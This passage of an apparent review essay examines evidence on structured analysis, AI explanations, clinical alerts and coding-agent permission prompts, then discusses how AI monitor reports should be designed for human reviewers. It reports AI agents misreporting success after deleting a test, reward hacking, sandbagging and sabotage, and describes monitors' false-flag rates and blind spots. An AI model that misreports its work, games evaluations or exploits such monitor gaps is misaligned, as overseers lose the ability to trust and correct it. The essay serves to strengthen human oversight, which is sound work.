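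Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment by Martha Whitesmith, published in 2019, that tested whether the version of ACH the British government taught its analysts reduces bias. ACH did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which evidence appeared. But the experiment had only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so ACH could still have some benefit.

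An older experiment with 24 people found that ACH reduced confirmation bias in people without analysis experience but not in people with it. Dhami and colleagues note that the experienced group had shown less bias to begin with. In a later experiment with 191 law students, ACH did not affect how likely they thought a suspect was to be guilty. Students with and without ACH training mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little confirmation bias for ACH to reduce. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

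Artner and colleagues describe two experiments from 2000 with military intelligence analysts. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. More recently, two researchers reviewed six experiments on ACH and concluded that it had little or no overall benefit and might do harm, although parts of it might be useful. One of the researchers had helped run several of those experiments, but the results described above support a similar conclusion.

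### Evidence for other techniques

Coulthart's review was more favourable, but he completed it before most of these experiments. In a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. He also concluded that weighing evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and a small experiment with 21 students supported this. This is hard to reconcile with ACH, which asks analysts to ignore evidence in favour of a hypothesis.

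A more recent review also found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but not for ACH. People who brainstorm separately and then pool their ideas produce more of them than the same number of people brainstorming face to face. Working separately first could help fill gaps in a matrix's list of explanations.

Artner and colleagues cite studies in which devil's advocacy did not lead people to rethink their assumptions and sometimes made them more confident in the view they already preferred. People may take a weak objection as proof that their view has survived a challenge. A machine that presents arguments for and against an answer could falsely reassure people in the same way if its opposing arguments are weak.

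Techniques that lead people to consider more possibilities can also make their predictions worse. Artner and colleagues describe two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing alternative scenarios reduced accuracy. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several possible futures, not to predict which will happen. That defence is reasonable for long-term planning, but a reviewer who must accept or reject a machine's output needs to know which answer is right.

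More flexible techniques have shown some promise. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded a programme called CREATE to develop new ways of structuring analysis. One of its systems, TRACE, let people choose how to work through a problem instead of following a set sequence. In an experiment, people reasoned better with TRACE than with a step-by-step technique or no technique. However, the participants were online workers with degrees, not analysts, and the researchers scored the quality of their reasoning rather than the accuracy of their conclusions.

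The systems in CREATE are harder to compare with one another. In the programme's own evaluation, volunteers chose which of six systems to use, and each development team made a video to attract them. People worked in groups of 12 or 24 on some systems and alone on others. Differences in performance could therefore come from who chose each system or how many people worked together, as well as from the structure the system imposed.

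*Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* compares professional analysts who worked in groups on a new online platform with analysts who used their organisations' normal methods. The platform combined group work with a new structured technique, so here too, even a large improvement in reasoning could not be credited to the technique alone.

IARPA's *Intelligence Value* describes how about 100 Australian researchers used SWARM, another system from the CREATE programme, to write a report in three weeks on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. This shows that a large group can use such a system to produce a report under time pressure, but not that the system made the report better.

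### A record that others can check

Supporters also defend structured techniques on grounds other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they force analysts to state their reasoning and examine alternatives. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions because it leaves an "audit trail" of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion about the power station can point to the rating for the turbine parts and ask how the conclusion would change if that rating were wrong.

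Heuer also objected to judging techniques by accuracy alone. A well-reasoned forecast that gives an event a 70% chance will still look wrong three times in ten, so he preferred to assess the quality of the analysis. This is a good argument against judging a technique by a single forecast, but errors average out over many cases. The tribes experiment largely avoids the problem because Bayes' theorem provides correct probabilities to compare with the analysts' answers.

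That experiment offers some support for the audit trail. Dhami and colleagues could compare the final conclusion with the earlier scoring for all 25 analysts who used ACH, but for only 16 of the 25 who did not. However, nine of the ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, so the matrix would have misled a reader who relied on it to learn why they reached that conclusion. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently.

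Even so, a visible mismatch gives a supervisor something to question. More structure might make the record more useful. Dhami and colleagues describe a study of 20 students in which some used a version of ACH that also had them state the premises behind each conclusion and prompted critical questions. These students stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. But neither study had a second person use the record to look for mistakes, so neither shows that an audit trail helps people catch them.

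Published intelligence reports don't always include such a trail. Artner and colleagues examined 63 American reports from 2013 and 2014 and found explicit signs of structured techniques in 18. These generally covered a wider range of outcomes than the others, as expected, since many of the techniques consisted of writing alternative scenarios. In one part of the sample, most of the reports with scenarios didn't explain how their authors had arrived at them, so readers couldn't check the reasoning.

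### When someone else fills in the matrix

The experiments on ACH provide only limited evidence about AI explanations, because a structured analytic technique organises analysts' own reasoning, whereas a machine's template organises what a reviewer reads. Participants had to build an answer from the evidence and had no machine recommendation to accept or reject, so the results provide no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

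Automating ACH might fix some of its problems. Software can add up the ratings correctly, make the probabilities total 100% and account for how common each explanation is. But automation may also remove ACH's benefits. ACH users became good judges of the evidence after making 48 judgments themselves, rating each of 12 facts against four tribes. A reviewer who receives 48 finished ratings may learn much less from them, and also has to consider whether any are wrong.

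One experiment came closer to this situation by giving people a completed matrix. Researchers showed 161 staff and students at a British university cases with two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, and told them how well each piece fitted each hypothesis. One group saw ACH's layout, with the hypotheses in columns. A second saw the same matrix with the hypotheses in rows. A third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

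The researchers designed one case so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, while those who considered opposing evidence would choose the other. Most people with ACH's layout and most who read paragraphs chose the hypothesis that the supporting evidence favoured. Most people with the hypotheses in rows chose the other one. The difference between the layouts was statistically significant (p = 0.009), although all three presented the same information.

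Reading along a row may make it easier to weigh everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next. If so, ACH's layout works against the technique's main purpose, even though analysts often draw it that way themselves. The finding rests on a single case and needs repeating, but it is rare evidence that layout alone can change a decision. Layout made little difference to whether people changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Between 75% and 78% of each group did so, excluding people whose first answer made the test impossible.

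The researchers then gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets similar cases in ACH's layout. About two-thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% followed ACH's rule of counting only opposing evidence. When the credibility of the evidence changed, 98% of those who weighed both sides responded correctly, compared with only three of the nine who followed ACH's rule. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason for caution about any template that scores answers only by the evidence against them.

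## Evidence from real workplaces and deployed systems

The analysts in the ACH experiments worked on one case, with no others waiting. People who oversee machines at work usually have a queue, may have seen thousands of similar outputs, and can harm someone if they make a mistake. Field evidence can show how people use explanations under these pressures, but usually nobody knows which outputs were wrong. An employer can therefore count how often staff accepted outputs, but not how many errors they caught.

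### Written reasons at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds technology with a social purpose. It received over 2,200 applications in 2024, and its staff normally screen out about half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment in which 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real applications to the 2024 health equity challenge.

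An application had to pass five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the product had reached the prototype stage, and the other two required judgment, such as whether the application was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each criterion, or the same recommendations with a written rationale.

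Even people who saw only the bare recommendation therefore knew which criterion to look at. The experiment shows the effect of adding prose to a checklist, so it can't show how much a checklist would help people who already have a prose explanation.

The table gives the share of decisions that agreed with GPT-4. People in the first column never saw its recommendations, so their figures show how often people agreed without seeing them. The middle rows combine those figures with the reported effects of each kind of help.

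| | No AI | Bare recommendation | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| GPT-4 recommended failing on a matter of fact | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| GPT-4 recommended failing on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Applications that people passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the rise in compliance came from the recommendation itself. The rationale made a clear difference only when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an application on a matter of judgment. In those cases, it raised agreement by a further 12 points (p = 0.006). Staff and experienced reviewers responded to the AI's help much as students did.

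This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification. A screener who doubts that a product has reached the prototype stage can check the application, with or without a rationale. But the screener can't look up a passage that settles whether the application is good enough, so a fluent rationale for why it isn't may be the closest thing to evidence they have.

### More compliance, but no better decisions

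The researchers' reported results on decision quality have changed between versions. *The Narrative AI Advantage* reported that people given bare recommendations chose applications that outside judges rated more highly than those chosen by people given rationales or no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) instead reported that both kinds of help led to better decisions than no AI, and that rationales added no further improvement. The latest version, as described in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), is closer to the first, finding that bare recommendations improved decisions and rationales did not. Rationales did not do better than bare recommendations in any version, and it is less certain whether they do better than no AI.

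Rationales could raise compliance without improving decisions because they mostly made people stricter. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the latest version, reports that people with rationales advanced fewer applications that a panel of four experts would have rejected, but also rejected substantially more that the panel would have advanced. The first change raises overall accuracy and the second lowers it.

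The researchers set GPT-4 to fail any application that scored below 75% on any criterion, because the organisers wanted to screen out more than half. They describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary. GPT-4 passed 42% of the applications, while people without AI passed 68%, so following its advice more closely meant rejecting more. With a more lenient threshold, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, and its rationales might have done less harm.

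In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, described how often people overrode GPT-4 when it recommended rejecting an application that the experts rated highly. They did so about 80% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and about 40% of the time when they also saw a rationale, so the detection rate for wrongful rejections halved.

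That is a very large effect, but it probably comes from only a few applications. GPT-4 recommended rejecting 28 of the 48, and the override rate across all 28 fell only from about 40% to 35%. A 40-point fall is possible only if it applied to a handful of them, probably no more than five, or if rationales made people more willing to override GPT-4's other rejections. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how persuasive GPT-4's argument against each one was.

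### What the time limit contributed

The screening software gave people a countdown of two and a half minutes per application, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. GPT-4's rationales were about 200 words long, which takes about 50 seconds to read at a normal speed, or a third of the time available. People spent no longer on applications with rationales than on those without, so any time they spent reading a rationale probably came out of the time for the application itself. The ward managers in Rollwagen and colleagues' eye-tracking study shifted their attention in the same way after much shorter reasons.

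The latest version of the paper, as Wright quotes it, describes the mechanism as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Records of mouse clicks give this some support. When GPT-4 gave a rationale for failing an application on a matter of fact, people who clicked more within the application were more likely to override GPT-4's decision. But people chose how much to click, and those who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find grounds for overriding it.

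Workload remains untested as a cause. In a 2025 abstract reposted on the website Ethical Psychology, the researchers attribute the effect to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. That is plausible, since a time limit leaves less time for each check, but everyone in the experiment had the same limit. A comparison with unhurried screeners would show whether people use rationales differently when they have time to test them.

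The term "field experiment" also slightly overstates how realistic the study was. The applications, criteria and organisation were real. But of the 228 participants, 156 were students or recent graduates and 72 were MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, although Wright describes them all as experienced evaluators. Nobody screened more than 30 applications, which is too few to show what happens after months of reading GPT-4's rationales.

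### Harsh grades from a machine

GPT-4's rejections changed more decisions than its recommendations to pass did. This is partly because people without AI already agreed with 78% of its recommendations to pass, which left less room for agreement to rise. People may also find a machine's negative judgments more convincing than its positive ones.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in June 2026, reports an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed the teachers a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. They told some that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. Monash Business School describes the experiment in *AI blind spot*.

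Teachers were significantly less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI, but they corrected overly generous grades about equally often whatever the source. Monash Business School describes the result as a 22% widening of the "grading fairness gap". Because that figure is relative, it can't be used to work out what share of the harsh grades teachers left uncorrected. Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

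The AI gave no reasons, so this effect doesn't depend on an explanation. Because the work and the grade were the same under both labels, the mistake was equally hard to find, and the label must have changed how closely teachers looked or how willing they were to intervene. Every grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show whether teachers who distrusted the AI would also have changed its correct grades.

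Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. A school that asks the teachers most confident with technology to check an AI's grades might therefore be choosing those most inclined to accept them.

### Drug-safety alerts

Hospitals have used machine warnings in a fixed format for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks it against the patient's allergies, illnesses and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can override the alert by going ahead with the prescription.

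*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a well-known review, found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override is a mistake only if the warning deserved action, and many warnings don't. For example, a warning may be about two drugs that the patient has taken together for years without trouble. High override rates don't by themselves prove alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to warnings because they see so many, although people often cite them as proof.

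*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) assessed whether overrides were appropriate, which most field studies do not do. Prescribers overrode about 53% of more than 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate as well. This suggests that prescribers inappropriately overrode roughly a quarter of all the alerts.

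The average covers large differences between types of alert. About 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode both kinds more than three-quarters of the time, so a hospital that tracked only override rates would have missed this difference.

The number of alerts matters as well as their quality. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. However, the study found no effect of workload itself, and clinicians did not gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. These findings suggest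 that people tire of warnings that add no new information, and that being busy is not enough to explain it.

### Ranking alerts and redesigning them

If uninformative alerts crowd out useful ones, a format that separates serious alerts from trivial ones should help. Paterno and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* by comparing two American hospitals whose software used the same information about drug interactions. One hospital showed all alerts the same way. The other sorted them into tiers by severity and displayed each tier differently.

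| Alerts that prescribers accepted | Same display for all | Tiered display |
|---|---|---|
| All interaction alerts | 10% | 29% |
| Most severe | 34% | 100% |
| Moderately severe | 10% | 29% |

Acceptance of the most severe alerts was 100% at the hospital with tiers because the software did not let prescribers continue until they had dropped one of the two drugs. The figures for moderately severe alerts are more informative, since prescribers could override those, and acceptance was still nearly three times as high as at the hospital without tiers.

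The tiers may have caused that difference by making moderate alerts stand out from trivial ones. But the two hospitals also had different staff and software, and nobody assigned the display at random. Paterno and colleagues also measured compliance without checking whether it was justified. If some of the moderate alerts were false alarms, part of the rise came from doctors changing prescriptions that were fine.

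A simulation avoids this problem because the researchers know which prescriptions are dangerous. In *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency and reduces prescribing errors in a scenario-based simulation*, Russ and colleagues (2014) redesigned alerts for allergies, drug interactions, and drugs that are unsafe with a patient's illness. Twenty prescribers from the US veterans' health system worked through patient scenarios with both the old and new alerts, in an order that varied between people.

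| Median | Original alerts | Redesigned alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing errors per person | 4 | 2 |
| Time to resolve alerts | 85 seconds | 56 seconds |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.024 for errors and p = 0.015 for time), and the prescribers also reported slightly less workload. They had no training on the new design. This is among the better evidence that changing the form of a machine's warning can reduce errors in professional work, and the new design also saved time.

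Russ and colleagues applied a package of human-factors principles, which aim to fit equipment to the way people perceive and think, to all three kinds of alert at once. These principles cover the wording of a warning, the grouping of information on the screen, and the visual difference between serious and minor risks. Because the changes were tested together, the study doesn't show which one was responsible for the gain. Either clearer layout or better information about the danger could have produced it alone.

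Buçinca and colleagues' forcing designs helped people catch more errors by making them stop and think. The prescribers in Russ and colleagues' study made fewer errors while spending a third less time on the alerts, so longer reflection can't explain their improvement. They probably found what they needed sooner, as we would expect if checking became easier.

The highlights in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment also saved time, but they made people miss more errors. A designer who measured only speed could not have distinguished those highlights from the redesigned alerts in Russ and colleagues' simulation. Russ and colleagues tested each prescriber in a short session with new alerts, so their results do not show how much of the benefit would remain after a year in which the redesigned alert had appeared several times a day, often for no good reason.

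### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, produce a newer kind of alert. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent may show the user the proposed action and ask for permission. These prompts have a fixed form, and a person may see dozens in a day.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. The company treated this as a sign of approval fatigue and built an automated classifier to make some of the decisions. Users may be fatigued, but the approval rate alone can't establish that. If 2% of the proposed actions were harmful, users who rejected 7% of prompts could have caught every harmful action or none of them. If most of the prompts were for harmless commands, a 93% approval rate could even be too low.

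People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. Fewer manual approvals are therefore poor evidence that people have stopped paying attention, though we can't tell from the interruptions whether they caught the errors that mattered.

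Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes three ways people oversee agents. They set the task and the agent's permissions beforehand, watch while it works, and reconstruct what happened afterwards. A permission prompt helps with only part of this, because it shows one action at a time. Some failures occur when what the agent is doing gradually drifts from what the user wanted, and each step may look reasonable when the prompt appears.

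Much of the damage may also occur in choices that never trigger a prompt. *Who's Aligned to Whom*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, were asked to analyse data with a coding agent and recommend a policy. At each of four points in the analysis, there were two defensible options. Unknown to the specialists, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

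The specialists chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Neither option was wrong, so this isn't overreliance in the strict sense, and deferring to a reasonable argument may do no harm when the options are close. The trial also had no group that saw the agent's preference without its argument, so it can't show how much the argument contributed. But the result means that a coin flip settled most of the analysis, and the specialists' accounts largely concealed this. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

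Some organisations ask reviewers to write down why they approved a machine's output, partly to make sure they have thought about it. Herdağdelen and colleagues' results suggest that when the machine gives reasons, reviewers reuse them as their written justification.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight requires, and that developers should design agents to support those skills. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and none of the studies of explanation formats lasted long enough to test the claim. A format that helps a skilled reviewer today could help the same person less after several years of approving an agent's work.

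## What the evidence implies for the output of AI monitors

Unlike a permission prompt, which asks a person about one action before it happens, an AI monitor often works after the event. It reads another AI's actions or reasoning and flags what looks harmful or dishonest, and a human reviewer then dismisses or escalates each flag. The full record can be extremely long, so the reviewer depends heavily on the monitor's report. The earlier experiments offer some guidance on how to design that report, but in most of them the AI was right at least half the time, whereas a monitor that looks for rare behaviour can be wrong in most of its flags.

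### What a reviewer receives

A monitor's simplest output is a score. *RH-Detect* (2026) is a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. It prompts a language model to read the record of an agent's work and return its reasoning and a number from 0 to 100.

Other monitors return a location. The monitor in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reads a record with numbered commands and returns only the numbers of those that carried out the hack. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an even simpler check in PaperBench, a test of AI research skills. A language model searches the agent's logs for forbidden web addresses and marks any matches for review.

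*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a fuller report, labeled "Overselling Success". It first describes how an agent that had to update some software tests announced that it had converted them, although it had deleted one. It then quotes the agent's reasoning, which mentions the deletion, and its final summary, which lists the tests as converted, so a reader can see the contradiction at once. But the excerpt omits parts of the summary, so readers have to follow the link to the full transcript to check whether the agent admitted the deletion elsewhere.

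Some reports also include a category and a severity level. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents assigns both, according to the web summary *openai coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts that needed human review. The monitor also flagged every conversation that employees had reported, but this is little evidence that it catches subtle misbehaviour if employees noticed only the obvious cases.

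A reviewer may read the work of several AI systems at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. An activation probe checks for warning signs in a model's internal activity rather than its writing.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic considers such methods increasingly urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A probe may therefore raise an alarm when the model has written no sentence that a report can quote.

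### When most flags are wrong

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions flags 9 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, it raises about 100 mistaken flags. The reviewer receives about 109 flags, of which about 8% are correct.

This is a good monitor, since it is 90 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one. But harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a flagged action is still about 11 times as likely to be harmless as harmful. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless actions.

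Measured error rates can be higher. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labelled for misbehaviour. When the auditors wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an AI hides what it can do. Some misbehaviour is also far more common than 10 in 10,000. Zhang found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of 8,600 coding sessions.

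| Harmful cases per 10,000 | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 109 | 8% |
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 508 | 2% |
| 200 | 90% | 1% | 278 | 65% |
| 200 | 80% | 5% | 650 | 25% |

In a single queue, therefore, most flags for exaggerated success could be correct while most flags for rare, serious harm are mistaken. A template that suits one kind of flag may not suit the other.

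The consequences of the reviewer's mistakes also change. The reviewer is now judging a flag, so overreliance means escalating a mistaken flag, which wastes time, while wrongly rejecting the output means dismissing a real flag, which allows harm. Suppose a persuasive explanation raised the share of flags a reviewer escalates by ten percentage points, for both mistaken and real flags. In the first example, that would add about ten needless escalations and one warranted one. The extra work would be worthwhile if the harm were serious enough.

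Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because someone who dismissed all 109 flags without reading them would be right 92% of the time. Reviewers may gradually start doing this, as hospital staff can when most alerts aren't useful.

The monitor doesn't flag the tenth harmful action, so it never reaches the reviewer and no template can help with it. It is one of 9,891 unflagged actions, and someone who read 100 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

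Extra layers of monitoring can improve the queue. If a second monitor kept 90% of the real flags and removed 90% of the mistaken ones, about 8 real and 10 mistaken flags would remain, but the share of harmful actions caught would fall from 90% to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes are related, more mistaken flags will remain, and those are likely to be the plausible near misses that people find hardest to reject.

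### A user study of failed coding agents

In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested structured reports on people who had to work out why a coding agent had failed. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each saw one failure as a raw record, one with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one as a structured report. The report contained the cause of the failure, an explanation of how it happened, recommended fixes and a diagram of the agent's steps.

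| | Raw record | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the cause, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Accuracy on the cause, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Time to understand, developers | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Confidence out of 7, developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

These are large improvements, but the structured report named the cause, so people could score well by repeating it. The software that classified the failures got 6 out of 32 wrong, and the results don't show what people did when a report contained such a mistake. Every record was also a real failure, so the study can't show whether a structured report helps people dismiss a mistaken flag or makes them believe it.

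Some of the numbers are also hard to interpret. Ten people who each gave one right or wrong answer could not average 89%, so the scores must include partial credit. The paper's table lists one planning failure among the 32 failures, but its discussion gives the share of planning failures as 43.8%.

AI-written reports do not guarantee that people will detect sabotage reliably either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors received two AI-written audits of each research project but were still not significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged projects from honest ones.

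None of the experiments described so far tested how the layout of a monitor's report affects people's ability to tell real flags from mistaken ones, so a template for such reports has to be based on evidence from other tasks.

### An invented case

A photography club asks an AI agent to free up space on its server. The agent deletes a folder of 412 photos, and a monitor flags the deletion. A one-sided report might read: "The agent deleted 412 photos although three of them had no copy in the archive." That is true, but it makes the deletion look worse than it was. A fuller template might look like this:

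| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Free up some space, but delete only duplicates." (line 2) |
| Flagged action | The agent deleted the folder "Picnic", which held 412 photos. (line 42) |
| Harmful explanation | The agent deleted three originals. It had found copies of only 409 photos in "Archive". (line 37) |
| Innocent explanation | The other three copies are in "Covers". The agent had copied three picnic photos there and renamed them. (line 29) |
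| Not examined | The contents of "Covers"; any instructions from outside this session |
| Track record | Of the last 150 flags with a similar score, 12 proved real (8%). |
| Reviewer's first decision | Dismiss, escalate or cannot tell. Which line decided it? |
| Monitor's verdict, shown afterwards | Deleted originals against instructions; moderate severity |

The reviewer opens "Covers", finds the three missing photos and dismisses the flag.

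### Quoted evidence and its location

The case for quoting evidence is fairly strong, because sources helped people tell right factual answers from wrong ones. But most people never clicked on a source, so a report should show the key lines as well as link to them.

The quotations should come straight from the record, because a language model can misquote. The debate experiments that worked best used software to mark genuine quotations. A monitor could return only line numbers, as in *Aligning Autoresearch*, and software could then insert the text of those lines. The reviewer would know that the quotations were real, but the monitor might still have chosen the wrong lines.

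Choosing which lines to quote is harder. *Aligning Autoresearch* prompts the monitor to leave out inspection and harmless setup. This makes the hack easy to locate, but in the photo case it would probably also remove line 37, which shows that the agent had checked for copies, and line 29, which suggests an innocent explanation. A report that quotes only incriminating lines could mislead a reviewer, much as coloured highlights misled students.

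Reviewers should therefore be able to keep reading, as people could with the ranked list of evidence, which worked better than a fixed selection. A monitor's report could show the two or three most relevant lines first and let the reviewer expand the text around them.

A quotation is little help when the problem is something the agent didn't do. If an agent says that a program works but never ran it, no single line shows the omission. The report would have to give the agent's claim and state that a search of the record found no test, so that reviewers could check the search. An alarm from an activation probe is harder to check, because reviewers can't inspect the internal activity directly. The report should identify the probe as the source of the alarm and should not add an unrelated quotation that looks suspicious.

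### An innocent explanation beside the harmful one

In the experiments on illegal posts and fact-checking, reasons for and against worked better than one-sided advice once the advice's error rate passed a certain threshold. A monitor whose flags are wrong 92% of the time is well past the thresholds in both experiments. But those thresholds apply only if every wrong decision is equally bad, and dismissing a real flag is usually worse than escalating a mistaken one.

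The next table applies the accuracy rates from the two experiments to 100 mistaken flags and 9 correct ones. It counts every wrong choice of legal provision as agreement with the AI, so it may overstate the number of needless escalations in the first two rows.

| Experiment and format | Mistaken flags escalated | Real flags escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal posts, one-sided | 54 | 7.8 |
| Illegal posts, for and against | 26 | 7.4 |
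| Fact-checking, one-sided | 65 | 7.8 |
| Fact-checking, for and against | 44 | 6.6 |

Based on the figures from the illegal posts, showing both sides would be better unless missing a harmful action did more than about 66 times as much harm as a needless escalation. Based on the fact-checking figures, the threshold is about 17 times. These numbers are only illustrative, because neither experiment tested people on advice that was wrong nine times out of ten. They still suggest that for minor misbehaviour, adding an innocent explanation would save a lot of work and do little harm. For something like the theft of private data, missing a case could easily do more than 66 times as much harm as checking one needlessly.

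Telling reviewers to escalate when in doubt would reduce this risk. In the experiment on illegal posts, the for-and-against format probably also improved sensitivity. If reviewers with that format became cautious enough to escalate 7.8 of the 9 real flags, signal detection theory predicts that they would also escalate about 33 mistaken flags, compared with 54 under one-sided advice. In the fact-checking experiment, sensitivity was about the same in both formats. People in that experiment had no source to check the two arguments against, so each explanation in a monitor's report should cite a line from the record.

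The monitor may be bad at writing the innocent explanation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts after a swarm of agents took part in a hack. It warned that the model GPT-5.6 Sol "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading (quoted in Hall and Thompson). A monitor that does this might present the agent's excuse as independent evidence. In the photo case, if the agent wrote "I have kept copies of everything", that would be such an excuse, whereas line 29 records something the agent did.

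A template that requires an innocent explanation for every flag will produce some very weak ones. Reviewers may take a weak explanation as a sign of guilt, much as weak objections to a view can strengthen people's belief in it. The template should therefore allow the entry "No innocent explanation found."

Some alternatives lie outside the agent. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes how researchers used the transcript tool Docent to find benchmarks with unsolvable problems. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for workplace agents, traces most of the observed reward hacking to faults in the tasks and scoring rather than to a strategy of deception. The agent may still have cheated in such cases, but the right response could be to repair the task as well as investigate the agent.

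### What the monitor did not examine

*Occamy-1.0* describes an audit that confirms reward hacking only if a specific action can be linked to manipulating the evaluation. If evidence is missing, the case stays "unknown" and goes to a person. This is better than forcing every case into "harmful" or "harmless", because the reviewer can see what is missing. For example, a reviewer who knows that the monitor never opened the folder "Covers" can check it.

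The evidence that a field listing gaps would help is indirect. People often overlook what a model's reasoning or a fault tree leaves out, but this does not show that listing the gaps would solve the problem. An entry such as "Other relevant information may exist" would probably do no better than the fault tree's branch for "all other problems". A specific entry such as "The contents of 'Covers'" at least gives the reviewer something to look up.

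A language model can't reliably list what it has overlooked. Ordinary software can fill in part of the field by recording which lines the monitor read, which files it opened and where it ran out of space. The field should stay empty when there is nothing specific to report, because reviewers will soon stop reading a warning that appears on all 109 flags.

### Confidence

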